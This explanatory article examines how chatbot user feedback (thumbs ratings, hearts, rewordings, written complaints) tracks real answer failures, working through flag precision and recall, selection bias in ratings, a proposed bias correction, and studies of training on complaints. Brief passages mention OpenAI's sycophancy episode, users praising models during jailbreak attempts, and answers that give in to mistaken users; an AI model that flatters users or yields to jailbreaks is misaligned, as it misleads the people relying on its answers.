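# What User Feedback Reveals About Chatbot Failures

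## How a chatbot failure becomes a user signal, or fails to

Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI use large language models to answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers train these models on huge collections of text and test them before release. But users then ask things that no tester thought of, and nobody can read millions of conversations to check the answers, so developers watch what users do. A *feedback signal* is anything a user does that may show what they thought of an answer. It is explicit if the user presses a feedback button, and implicit if it comes from their behaviour or wording, such as asking the same thing again. A *flag* is a negative signal attached to one answer or conversation.

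In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described comparing versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and using those votes to train one update. "A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," the company wrote. That is plausible, but a user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was bad or because it wasn't what they hoped to hear. A lot can also go wrong without anyone voting.

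### What users do, and what developers see of it

The most common feedback buttons are a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside the answer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found a feedback tool in 32. Clicking a thumb often opens a short form with preset reasons, such as "inaccurate", and a box for comments. The developer therefore receives a vote, sometimes a reason, and some of the surrounding conversation, though most of the products didn't show users how much of the conversation was shared.

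When a user votes on a response, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training even if that user has opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a vote and detaches it from the user's ID before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic does not combine the vote with the user's other chats, and it excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied that content into the chat. A reviewer checking a disputed summary of a Drive document may therefore have the summary but not the document.

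Even with the full conversation, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be hard to interpret. When Frik and colleagues tested designs with 13 eBay users, participants disagreed about whether they were rating the text just generated or the whole feature. Some of those asked to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, at first ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Reports typically reach the developer through a separate form, so the most serious complaints may end up in a different queue from the ratings.

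Emoji reactions work like thumbs ratings but have a narrower meaning. In Meta AI, a user can hold a finger on an answer and leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict those hearts. Each training record held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a 1 if the user left a heart or a 0 if not. The answers marked 0 therefore included bad ones as well as good ones whose readers never thought of leaving a heart.

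When a user clicks the regenerate button to get a new answer to the same request, the developer sees both answers and the click but not the reason for it. Users also ask for a new answer by typing, and the labelling scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates these requests from criticism and from requests to continue an answer that broke off. If a user interrupts an answer, the log can record where the text stopped, but not whether the user had spotted a mistake or already had what they needed.

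A user's next message is a richer signal, and it is already in the log. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts negative reactions into four kinds: rewording the request, objecting with a correction ("No, I wanted..."), objecting without one ("That's incorrect"), and asking for something the answer should have contained. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies the same categories to every user message after the first. In one of its examples, a user asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. The chatbot may have forgotten the label, or the user may have thought of it only after seeing the plot. Rewording is even more ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a user who asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then 20 more "creative" ones, then another 20. The paper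 counts the last message as a new attempt at the same request, though a user who liked the list might send the same message.

Finding these messages at scale requires software, which makes mistakes. One researcher on Don-Yehiya and colleagues' team marked 101 pieces of feedback by hand in a set of conversations. The team's automatic method found 58 of them, along with 76 passages the researcher had not marked. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) ran a sentiment classifier over programmers' messages to a Google coding assistant. It often misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so they had to remove the logs and run it again.

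When a user leaves, the developer sees only their last message. Sometimes the context explains the exit. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 complaints to a Chinese assistant from Tencent, and over 83% of those conversations ended straight after a poor reply to the complaint. Without a complaint, the developer can't tell whether the user left satisfied or disgusted. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on training a small model from user reactions, sensibly treat silence and moving on without comment as no clear verdict.

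### What counts as a failure

A *failure* is an answer that a careful reviewer, using a stated standard and the full conversation, would judge wrong, harmful or unfit for the request. The standard must not depend on the user's mood, so none of these acts can define a failure. It might be a published document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, or the list of requirements in the request. The reviewer needs the full conversation because the user may have stated a requirement several messages before the answer that breaks it.

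Hong and colleagues do not separate chatbot failures from user dissatisfaction. They treat user feedback as the ground truth about user experience, and the most common fault among their negative cases is that the answer was too long. This is a reasonable way to measure whether people like a product, but it cannot measure how many failures users miss, because it counts a failure that pleased the user as a success.

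Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their sentiment scores are an imperfect measure of chatbot failure, because a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

| | User displeased | User not displeased |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer failed** | A user asks for a vegetarian soup, gets a recipe with chicken stock, and sees it. | A user asks when the pharmacy closes on a holiday, gets the wrong hour, and says thanks. |
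| **Answer sound** | A tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the correct answer is yes. | A cook asks for 350°F in Celsius, gets about 177, and carries on. |

The tenant's thumbs-down is a *false alarm*, a flag on an answer that did not fail. The pharmacy answer is a *missed failure* because it failed and nobody flagged it. The user may well discover the error hours after closing the chat, when they arrive to find the pharmacy closed.

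### From failure to flag

For a failure to reach the developer as a flag, the user has to notice it and then do something about it. In probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(flag | failure) = P(notice | failure) × P(act | notice)

The share of failures that users flag is the share they notice multiplied by the share of those they report, so a low rate at either step keeps the total low. If users noticed every failure but pressed a button for only one in a hundred, 99% of failures would go unflagged.

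Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured something close to both links. They gave 180 people three everyday planning tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Two of the three prepared answers each broke one stated requirement. Half the participants first answered clarifying questions from the assistant. The other half later reported noticing the specific error in 50% of the faulty answers, and had named it in writing for 38%. Across both groups, participants named the error in 72% of cases where they reported noticing it, and in 4% or fewer of the rest.

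Both figures probably overstate how often real users notice errors and act on them. The requirements were on the screen beside the chat, and the researchers asked whether participants had noticed each error only after explaining it, when it is easy to believe one had seen it. Acting took almost no effort because a questionnaire asked every participant what they would change. In ordinary use, the feedback button is optional and users have other things to do. Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns.

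Participants who only suspected a problem accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, nearly as often as those who noticed nothing (92%). Those who noticed the specific issue accepted it 24% of the time.

Whether users notice a failure also depends on what kind it is. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted one broken requirement and one factual error for each person. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the factual error, which participants could catch only by comparing the answer with its source. The sample is tiny, but the direction makes sense, because people know what they asked for and often ask because they don't know the facts. If this pattern holds, flags will over-represent the failures that users can check for themselves.

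In a sample of 100 exchanges with a 2019 chatbot, recorded outside the laboratory, annotators had marked 48 errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 instances of negative feedback. Even if each of the 11 responded to a different error, more than three-quarters of the errors drew no reaction in the text. Earlier researchers had a category for this, "Ignore and Continue". Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because applying it requires already knowing where the errors are, which developers reading their own logs don't know either.

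Sound answers have a parallel chain:

P(flag | sound) = P(dislike | sound) × P(act | dislike)

Users sometimes want to change a chatbot's answer even when it is correct. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted fully correct answers unchanged 61% of the time without clarifying questions and 76% of the time with them. Wanting a change is milder than disliking an answer, and some participants just preferred another option. Others reported a violation that did not exist.

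### A worked example

*Precision* and *recall* summarise how well flags track failures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are failures. Recall is the share of failures that are flagged, or P(flag | failure).

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and 500,000 of them fail. Users notice 30% of the failures and dislike 2% of the sound answers. In both cases, 4% of these users press thumbs-down.

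| | Failed answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Noticed as failures, or disliked | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| Flagged | 6,000 | 7,600 |

The developer receives 13,600 flags, of which 6,000 are right. Precision is 6,000 / 13,600, or 44%. Recall is 6,000 / 500,000, or 1.2%.

Recall is low mainly because few users who notice a failure press the button. Of the 494,000 failures that nobody flagged, users noticed 144,000 and did not notice the other 350,000. Recall would reach 30% if users pressed the button for every failure they noticed, but only 4% if they noticed every failure and pressed it as rarely as they do now.

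The pressing rate does not affect precision, so long as it is the same in both columns. Doubling it to 8% would give the developer 27,200 flags, of which 44% would still be right. Precision is low mainly because users dislike some sound answers. The dislike rate for sound answers is 2%, against 30% for failures, but it applies to nineteen times as many answers. Halving it to 1% would raise precision to 61%, and so would doubling the share of failures that users notice.

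Precision can therefore fall when a developer's model improves. Suppose failures fall to 250,000 and users behave as before. True flags drop to 3,000, false alarms rise slightly to 7,800, and precision falls to 28%. A team that reads only flagged conversations would find a smaller share of real failures among them after the improvement, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its users or its model.

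The chain leaves out users who flag a failed answer for an unrelated reason, such as its tone, without noticing the error. If users dislike 2% of the 350,000 unnoticed failures and flag the same 4% of those, that adds 280 true flags. Precision rises to 45% and recall to 1.3%, so the simpler formula introduces little error here.

By these numbers, a thumbs-down is still useful for finding failures. A flagged answer is almost nine times as likely to have failed as an answer picked at random, 44% against 5%. The lack of a flag is almost no evidence that an answer succeeded, since 4.95% of unflagged answers failed too. A developer who took the flag rate of 0.14% for the failure rate would underestimate it by a factor of about 37.

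The developer in the example sees only the 10 million answers and the 13,600 flags. To learn that 500,000 answers failed, someone has to judge an *audit sample*, a random selection of flagged and unflagged conversations, against the stated standard. The example assumes that every displeased user has the same 4% chance of pressing the button, but real users probably differ.

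## Who rates answers, and what the unrated ones hide

Most users never rate anything. In the Google logs that Nam and colleagues studied, about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) had thumbs ratings, and Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Physicians who tried a chatbot inside their hospital's record system rated answers more often. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports ratings on 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%.

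Feedback in the user's own words is also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found such feedback in about 39,000, just under 4%.

People who have joined a study give feedback more often than ordinary users, who have made no commitment to take part. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial of a genomics assistant in which 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. That is a response rate of 86%, but the true rate may have been higher because each form covered a whole analysis, which could run over several conversations.

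### Thumbs and tone at Google

Nam and colleagues studied whether programmers revealed more in their messages to a coding assistant than through its rating buttons. They started with over 10,000 Google employees who used the assistant between March and May 2025, dropped everyone with ten or fewer requests, and picked 372 of the rest at random. These fairly regular users had about 6,300 conversations in nine weeks but left only about 200 ratings, so at least 170 or so of them never rated an answer. The real number is probably higher, because some people rate repeatedly.

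The researchers treated each message after the first as a reaction to the answer before it, and had a language model grade its tone on a five-point scale. The model graded about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. Together, that is more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. It graded 75% as neutral, and the remaining 17% were opening messages, which had no answer to react to.

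To check the grades, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each class and judged whether the user seemed satisfied. The model's label matched theirs 75% of the time overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The neutral figure matters most because that class is so large. If the researchers drew the 50 by the model's label, as seems likely, they saw some satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a quarter of the "neutral" messages. That would be about 19% of all turns, more than twice what the model found.

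Only 32 turns had both a thumbs vote and a user message whose tone the model graded as something other than neutral. In a direct comparison on those turns, vote and tone tended to agree, but the sample is too small to tell how reliably.

Nam and colleagues also averaged each programmer's tone over four weeks and compared it with whether that person used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Conversations with a negative average lasted about 10 turns, against 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Struggling users do need more turns, but part of the difference arises because a long conversation has more chances to contain a negative message, and one is enough to make an otherwise neutral conversation negative.

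Reading users' tone gives developers far more feedback than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, but it still misses most answers. The researchers used the median to set the ten-request threshold, which excluded roughly half the users. Some of them may have stopped early because the assistant didn't help them.

### Who votes, and why others don't

There is little evidence on who rates chatbot answers. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. It found two weak associations: daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments.

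Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, and they warn that their sample represents neither ChatGPT users nor the people who rate. The answers support this warning. About 40% of all respondents said they used the thumbs at least half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% of turns being rated. Part of the gap arises because the survey asked about uses rather than turns, and one use may involve a dozen answers. The rest probably comes from who agrees to fill in a survey about feedback and how well they remember what they did.

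Of the 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the feedback features, 27 said they didn't know about them, 21 had no time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing. Satisfaction therefore explains some of the missing feedback in this small group, but less than lack of awareness, time or interest does.

Users who dislike an answer can respond without rating it. The 16 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed described rewording the request, starting a new chat, trying a different chatbot, or finishing the work themselves. "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting," one said. Some admitted that under time pressure they pasted the answer into their work after a glance, so they would have had no opinion to record. Several also found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer even when they could tell that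 something was.

Five of the 16, including schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. They used them for things like medical questions and clothing recommendations. They were especially likely to give up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but if novices generally don't give feedback, developers hear least from the users who may be least able to spot a bad answer.

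Feedback is mostly positive for some chatbots and mostly negative for others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled 563,612 ratings of Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up. The hospital pilot had 25 thumbs-up and 22 thumbs-down, while the Google programmers wrote about seven negative messages for every positive one. These are different products with different users, and nobody knows how satisfied the majority who gave no feedback were with any of them. A developer therefore can't take for granted whether feedback overrepresents annoyed users or satisfied ones, or by how much.

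Even within one product, how negative the feedback looks depends on whether the developer reads votes or written comments. In the hospital pilot, 47% of votes were negative, but 72% of the comments (13 of 18) came with a negative vote. No one left any feedback on drafting sections of patient notes, which made up 15% of use.

### The arithmetic of a biased sample

When users don't rate an answer because they were content, or because they were so fed up that they left, the remaining ratings can misrepresent the chatbot's quality. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random* because whether a rating is missing depends on the quality it is supposed to measure. This is a form of *selection bias*, the error that arises when rated answers differ systematically from unrated ones. If a server fault deleted every tenth rating instead, the developer would lose only some precision.

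A short formula gives the size of the error. Let Q be the true quality of the system, meaning here the share of answers that satisfy the user. Let r1 be the share of satisfied users who rate, and r0 the share of dissatisfied users who do. Suppose also that everyone who rates votes as they feel. Then a fraction Q·r1 of all answers get a thumbs-up and a fraction (1−Q)·r0 get a thumbs-down, so the share of positive ratings is:

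Q·r1 / (Q·r1 + (1−Q)·r0)

When satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at the same rate, r1 and r0 cancel and the result is Q. Otherwise the result also depends on the ratio of r1 to r0, and it can be far from Q. For example, if 83% of 10,000 answers satisfy the user and 1% of the satisfied users vote, they leave 83 thumbs-up. If 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users vote, they leave about 162 thumbs-down. The developer then sees 83 positive ratings out of 245, or 34%, even though 83% of users were satisfied.

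The 9.5 comes from dividing positive ratings by negative ones, which gives Q/(1−Q) multiplied by r1/r0. True quality of 83% means 4.88 satisfied users for each dissatisfied one, while a 34% score means 0.515 thumbs-up for each thumbs-down. The first number is about 9.5 times the second. Other ratios do this to the same system:

| How often dissatisfied users rate, compared with satisfied ones | Positive share of ratings when true quality is 83% |
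|---|---|
| One-third as often | 94% |
| Equally often | 83% |
| 3 times as often | 62% |
| 9.5 times as often | 34% |
| 30 times as often | 14% |

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for who chooses to vote. If the half-million Claude ratings were a random sample of all answers, they would give the satisfaction rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But they come from people who chose to vote, so an 80% positive rate could reflect true satisfaction of 92% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to vote, or 57% if satisfied users were three times as likely.

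Trends are a little more reliable than levels, because a bias leaves the direction of change intact as long as it stays constant. Claude's positive share rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in July 2025. Anthropic released better models in that time, so the rise may well be real. But the same rise would appear with no change in quality if dissatisfied users became about half as likely to vote, relative to satisfied ones. *Who's in Charge?* notes that the mix of people giving feedback may have shifted over the period, and reports that software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations.

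### An attempt to correct the average

The 83% and 34% come from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), which gives them as the true and apparent quality of a real chatbot deployment. The paper cites an earlier filing, Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025), so the case is the inventors' own account, and no independent group has confirmed it. The arithmetic is still sound, and the proposed correction is worth following in detail, mainly to see where it gets stuck.

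The developer first groups conversations by topic. Software converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program puts similar requests together. For each topic, the developer then counts the answers, the ratings and the thumbs-up.

A statistical model of who rates answers then estimates, for each topic, the share of satisfied users and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. When a topic has only a handful of ratings, the model pulls that topic's estimate towards the overall average, so that three negative votes don't make the whole topic look bad.

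Finally, the method averages the topics' satisfaction rates, weighting each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of ratings. Suppose 8,000 answers are about writing and 2,000 are about coding, and 90% of writers and 50% of coders are satisfied. If writers rate 1% of their answers and coders rate 4%, each topic yields 80 ratings, and the plain average of the ratings is 70%. Weighting by traffic gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, which is the true satisfaction rate.

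The reweighting works in this example because, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users rate answers equally often. If dissatisfied coders rate more often than satisfied ones, the 50% for coding is wrong and reweighting doesn't correct it, so the method also needs the model of who rates.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested this without real users. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. By that standard, the true share of satisfactory answers was 62%. They then simulated users who rated some of the answers, always in line with GPT-4's score. In each topic, dissatisfied users were more likely than satisfied ones to leave a rating, by a random factor whose maximum the researchers varied. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

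| Maximum factor | Plain average | Topic reweighting alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 26 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives errors of 4 to 13 points for the full method and 25 to 43 for the plain average. The second range makes the plain average look worse than it was, because it leaves out the case where both groups voted equally often and the average was off by only 2.5 points. In that case the correction made the estimate considerably worse, because it assumed a bias that wasn't there. When the bias was strong, the full method was clearly better.

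Only the full method used outside knowledge, starting with a rough idea of how often each kind of user votes. At a maximum factor of 10, the four versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, even though some of them were quite elaborate.

### Why the votes can't settle it

For any topic, the developer knows the number of thumbs-up per answer, which equals Q·r1, and the number of thumbs-down per answer, which equals (1−Q)·r0. These two equations have three unknowns, so many combinations of Q, r1 and r0 fit the votes equally well.

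The 83 thumbs-up and 162 thumbs-down described earlier are consistent with very different levels of quality. Quality could be 83% if 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users vote, 50% if those rates are 1.7% and 3.2%, or 34% if everyone votes about 2.4% of the time. The counts only rule out quality below 0.8% or above 98.4%, since at least 83 users were satisfied and at least 162 were not. A more sophisticated model can't narrow this range, because the counts don't distinguish a good system whose dissatisfied users vote more often from a bad one whose users vote at the same rate whether satisfied or not.

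Someone therefore has to supply a third number. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, and they allowed wide margins of error around both values. They argue that any operator can set these values from a dashboard without judging any answers.

This is the weakest part of the paper. A dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of all answers, which is Q·r1, so finding r1 requires knowing the quality, Q. The paper assumes that Q is about 50%. Then r1 is twice the thumbs-up rate, and the ratio of the two voting rates is thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. According to the paper, this isn't circular because any quality between 30% and 70% would give values within its margins. But putting the values from the 50% assumption back into the formula gives a quality of exactly 50%, whatever the votes were.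 In the deployment that motivates the paper, the assumption would set the ratio at about 1.9, but the ratio would have to be 9.5 if the gap between 34% and 83% came entirely from dissatisfied users voting more. Differences between topics may explain some of that gap, but 83% is outside the paper's 30% to 70% range anyway.

The simulation also tested the method under easier conditions than a real deployment would. It drew satisfied users' voting rates from between 2% and 12%, so the assumed 7% was the midpoint. At the main setting, 17% of the answers received a rating, although the paper's own figure for real systems is 0.5% to 5%. The clustering program also set aside about half the answers because they didn't fit any topic, so a developer using the method would have no estimate for that half.

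The full method produces wide intervals that reflect its uncertainty. In the main test, its estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Over 50 simulated runs, the interval was typically 40 points wide and always contained the true value. Topic reweighting alone produced intervals about 6 points wide that never contained it. The wide interval is preferable, but it is too wide to show a developer whether last week's update lowered quality by three points.

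Even with the right voting rates, the corrected figure would be the share of users who were satisfied, not the share of answers that were sound. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking it against a small set of conversations that people have judged. An audit sample could serve as that set if the reviewers look for failures as well as user displeasure.

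## How often a complaint points to a real error

Users who complain in writing often give a reason, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't show. Their messages are therefore the best available guide to why other users may have clicked thumbs-down, though people who write may have different complaints from people who only click. When users give a reason, a reader can consider whether the answer failed or the user wanted something else.

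### Five types of written feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Their categories were praise and four kinds of negative reaction, and all five can follow a sound answer.

| Type | Example | Number | How it can follow a sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rewording the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | The first wording was vague. |
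| Objecting with a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 | The user has added a requirement. |
| Objecting without a correction | "You're wrong." | 13 | The user is mistaken. |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | The user wants reassurance or more detail. |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 | The answer did what the user wanted. |

Only 31 of the 92 negative messages told the chatbot that it was wrong. The other 61 repeated the request or asked for more. The researchers describe a request for clarification as a sign that the answer was heading in the right direction. When they trained a model on negative feedback, they used only the messages that said the chatbot was wrong, which they assumed were the strongest signal.

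The types can also be hard to tell apart. The examples for rewording and correcting are almost interchangeable, and when a second person labelled some of the conversations, the two annotators chose the same type for 79% of the messages that both considered feedback. It can be just as hard to decide whether a message is feedback at all. One user asked how a chatbot worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The team's software labelled this a request for clarification, but the researcher who read it considered it a new question.

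Even when a user explicitly corrects a chatbot, its answer may have been sound. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe suited the original request, but it would have been a failure if the user had already mentioned being vegan.

### Complaints as a noisy signal

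Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback in every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

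These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and the WildChat sample is small. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent, with one set of scores implying that about two-thirds of the labelled messages contained feedback and another implying about a quarter. But if the WildChat count is even roughly right, treating written feedback as a sign of failure is a problem, because a label that fits 85 out of 86 messages can't separate failed answers from sound ones.

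Automatic detection adds more noise. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions and examples for finding feedback in the same conversations. Of the messages it marked, 61% contained feedback (precision), and it found 36% of all the feedback (recall). These figures don't measure how often feedback points to a real failure. If two-thirds of the messages contained feedback, marking every message would have scored better on both measures. On short excerpts, the model reached 100% precision and 69% recall, but every excerpt ended with feedback, so the perfect precision means little.

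The team also checked whether refusals or badly written requests caused the complaints. From each dataset they sampled 1,000 answers that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up less than 3% of every group, with no meaningful difference between types of feedback. The quality of the request was linked to complaints in only one dataset, LMSYS. Requests there that led to complaints scored 0.23 on an average of seven qualities, such as being specific, while random requests scored 0.31. In WildChat the two scores were almost equal.

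The LMSYS requests that led to praise scored lowest, at 0.18. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. A reviewer applying those rules would call the resulting answers failures, so praise can mislead a developer too.

Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback results from unsatisfying answers, but their evidence doesn't show that most of it points to chatbot failures. They ruled out refusals and, in one dataset, poor requests as explanations. Users could still have been mistaken or changed their minds, and nobody checked whether the answers were wrong.

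### Training on complaints

If feedback separates good answers from bad ones, training a model on it should improve the model. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported large gains from training on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 served as an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) asked to grade or compare answers, and rated the trained model above the untrained one in 78% of comparisons. But training the same model on randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain did not come from the praise. Training on both the praised answers and answers that users had objected to gave 79%.

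Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training a chatbot. In each version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers from 20,000 conversations, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten answers. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. The table gives the scores for models trained on WildChat conversations, and higher is better.

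| Training data | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, long requests | Mistral, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26 | −19 |
| Random conversations, answers rewritten from scratch | 6.2 | 6.0 | 29 | 56 |
| Conversations with complaints, answers rewritten from scratch | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28 | 52 |
| Conversations with complaints, answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23 | 32 |

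Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions and the worst on long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than it started. Training on LMSYS conversations gave a similar pattern, except that Mistral did no better on short questions.

As one explanation, the researchers suggest that the long requests spell out what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, a model that has learned from other people's complaints to leave out bacon would give a worse answer to someone who asks for a carbonara recipe.

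The rewritten answers had already done badly before any training. Liu and colleagues compared them with answers written from scratch, using a reward model, a program trained to score answers roughly as people would. The answers written with the complaint scored higher in only 19% of comparisons for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat. Showing the reward model the complaint raised those figures to 48% and 44%.

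### What a complaint adds to a second attempt

In a 2026 reply to these results, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints do help models correct their answers, and that automatic judges fail to detect this.

The team first removed complaints that reflected one person's taste or situation. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to classify whether each complaint, taken from real conversations, should apply to every user who asks the same thing. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and crucial omissions counted, while requests such as "Make it shorter" did not. By this test, 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone.

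A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's verdicts, upheld 86.1%, rejected 7.3%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the other 6.7%. The paper doesn't break the rejected verdicts down by direction. If all the rejected and unjudged verdicts were wrong in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 34% or as high as 62%. The annotator also saw the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely.

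The 47.9% also only approximates the share of complaints that point to a failure. A complaint can sound like a matter of taste even when the answer failed, as when a user who asked for one paragraph and got five writes "Make it shorter". A user may also confidently report an error that isn't there, and the model could check such reports only against its own knowledge.

Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, then tried to improve 1,000 real answers that users had complained about. Each model tried once after seeing the complaint and once without seeing it. A stronger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each new answer addressed the complaint.

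The researchers also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about coding and mathematics. In one example, they cut the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated users then complained, with varying amounts of detail.

| What the model saw | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Real answer, no complaint | 70% | 26% |
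| Real answer and the user's complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Planted error, no complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Planted error, "wrong" | 90% | 60% |
| Planted error, what the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| Planted error, how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The large model addressed 70% of the real complaints without being shown them. This is some evidence that the filtered complaints were mostly about faults in the answers, since a model can't easily account for personal details it hasn't been given, such as that a user is vegan.

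Of these simulated complaints, the bare "wrong" is the closest to a thumbs-down. It raised the repair rate by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. But for one of the four kinds of planted error, a reversal of cause and effect, it lowered the large model's rate from 85% to 80%. All of the simulated complaints were meant to be true. A real thumbs-down may be a false alarm, and calling a sound answer "wrong" could easily lead a model to spoil it, which the researchers didn't test.

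The results for real complaints are much less certain than those for planted errors. Human annotators repeated some of the judge's checks, and the paper measures their agreement by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 real complaints the annotators could judge.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high. If the judge and the annotator each called 80% of answers fixed, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 76%. They would still disagree on about one case in four, which is a lot when the gain for the large model is 19 points.

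Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink the gap between answers written with and without the complaint, making the benefit look smaller than it is. But the judge was given what the user had asked for, and may have accepted answers too readily when they repeated the user's words. It also checked whether the model had done what the user wanted, so an answer that gave in to a mistaken user could count as a repair.

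### Why an LLM judge can miss the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate which of the two new answers was better, this time without showing it the complaint. For real conversations and the large model, it rated the answer written without the complaint better 55% of the time and the one written with it better 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. These ratings may not be mistaken, since both answers may have fixed the problem and the one written without the complaint may have been better in other ways.

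The researchers looked only at cases where the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. The judge preferred the answer that fixed the problem in only 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable. If the filter missed a personal wish, a judge that saw only the original request would have no reason to favour the answer that granted it. Given the kappa of 0.24, some of the supposed repairs may not have been repairs.

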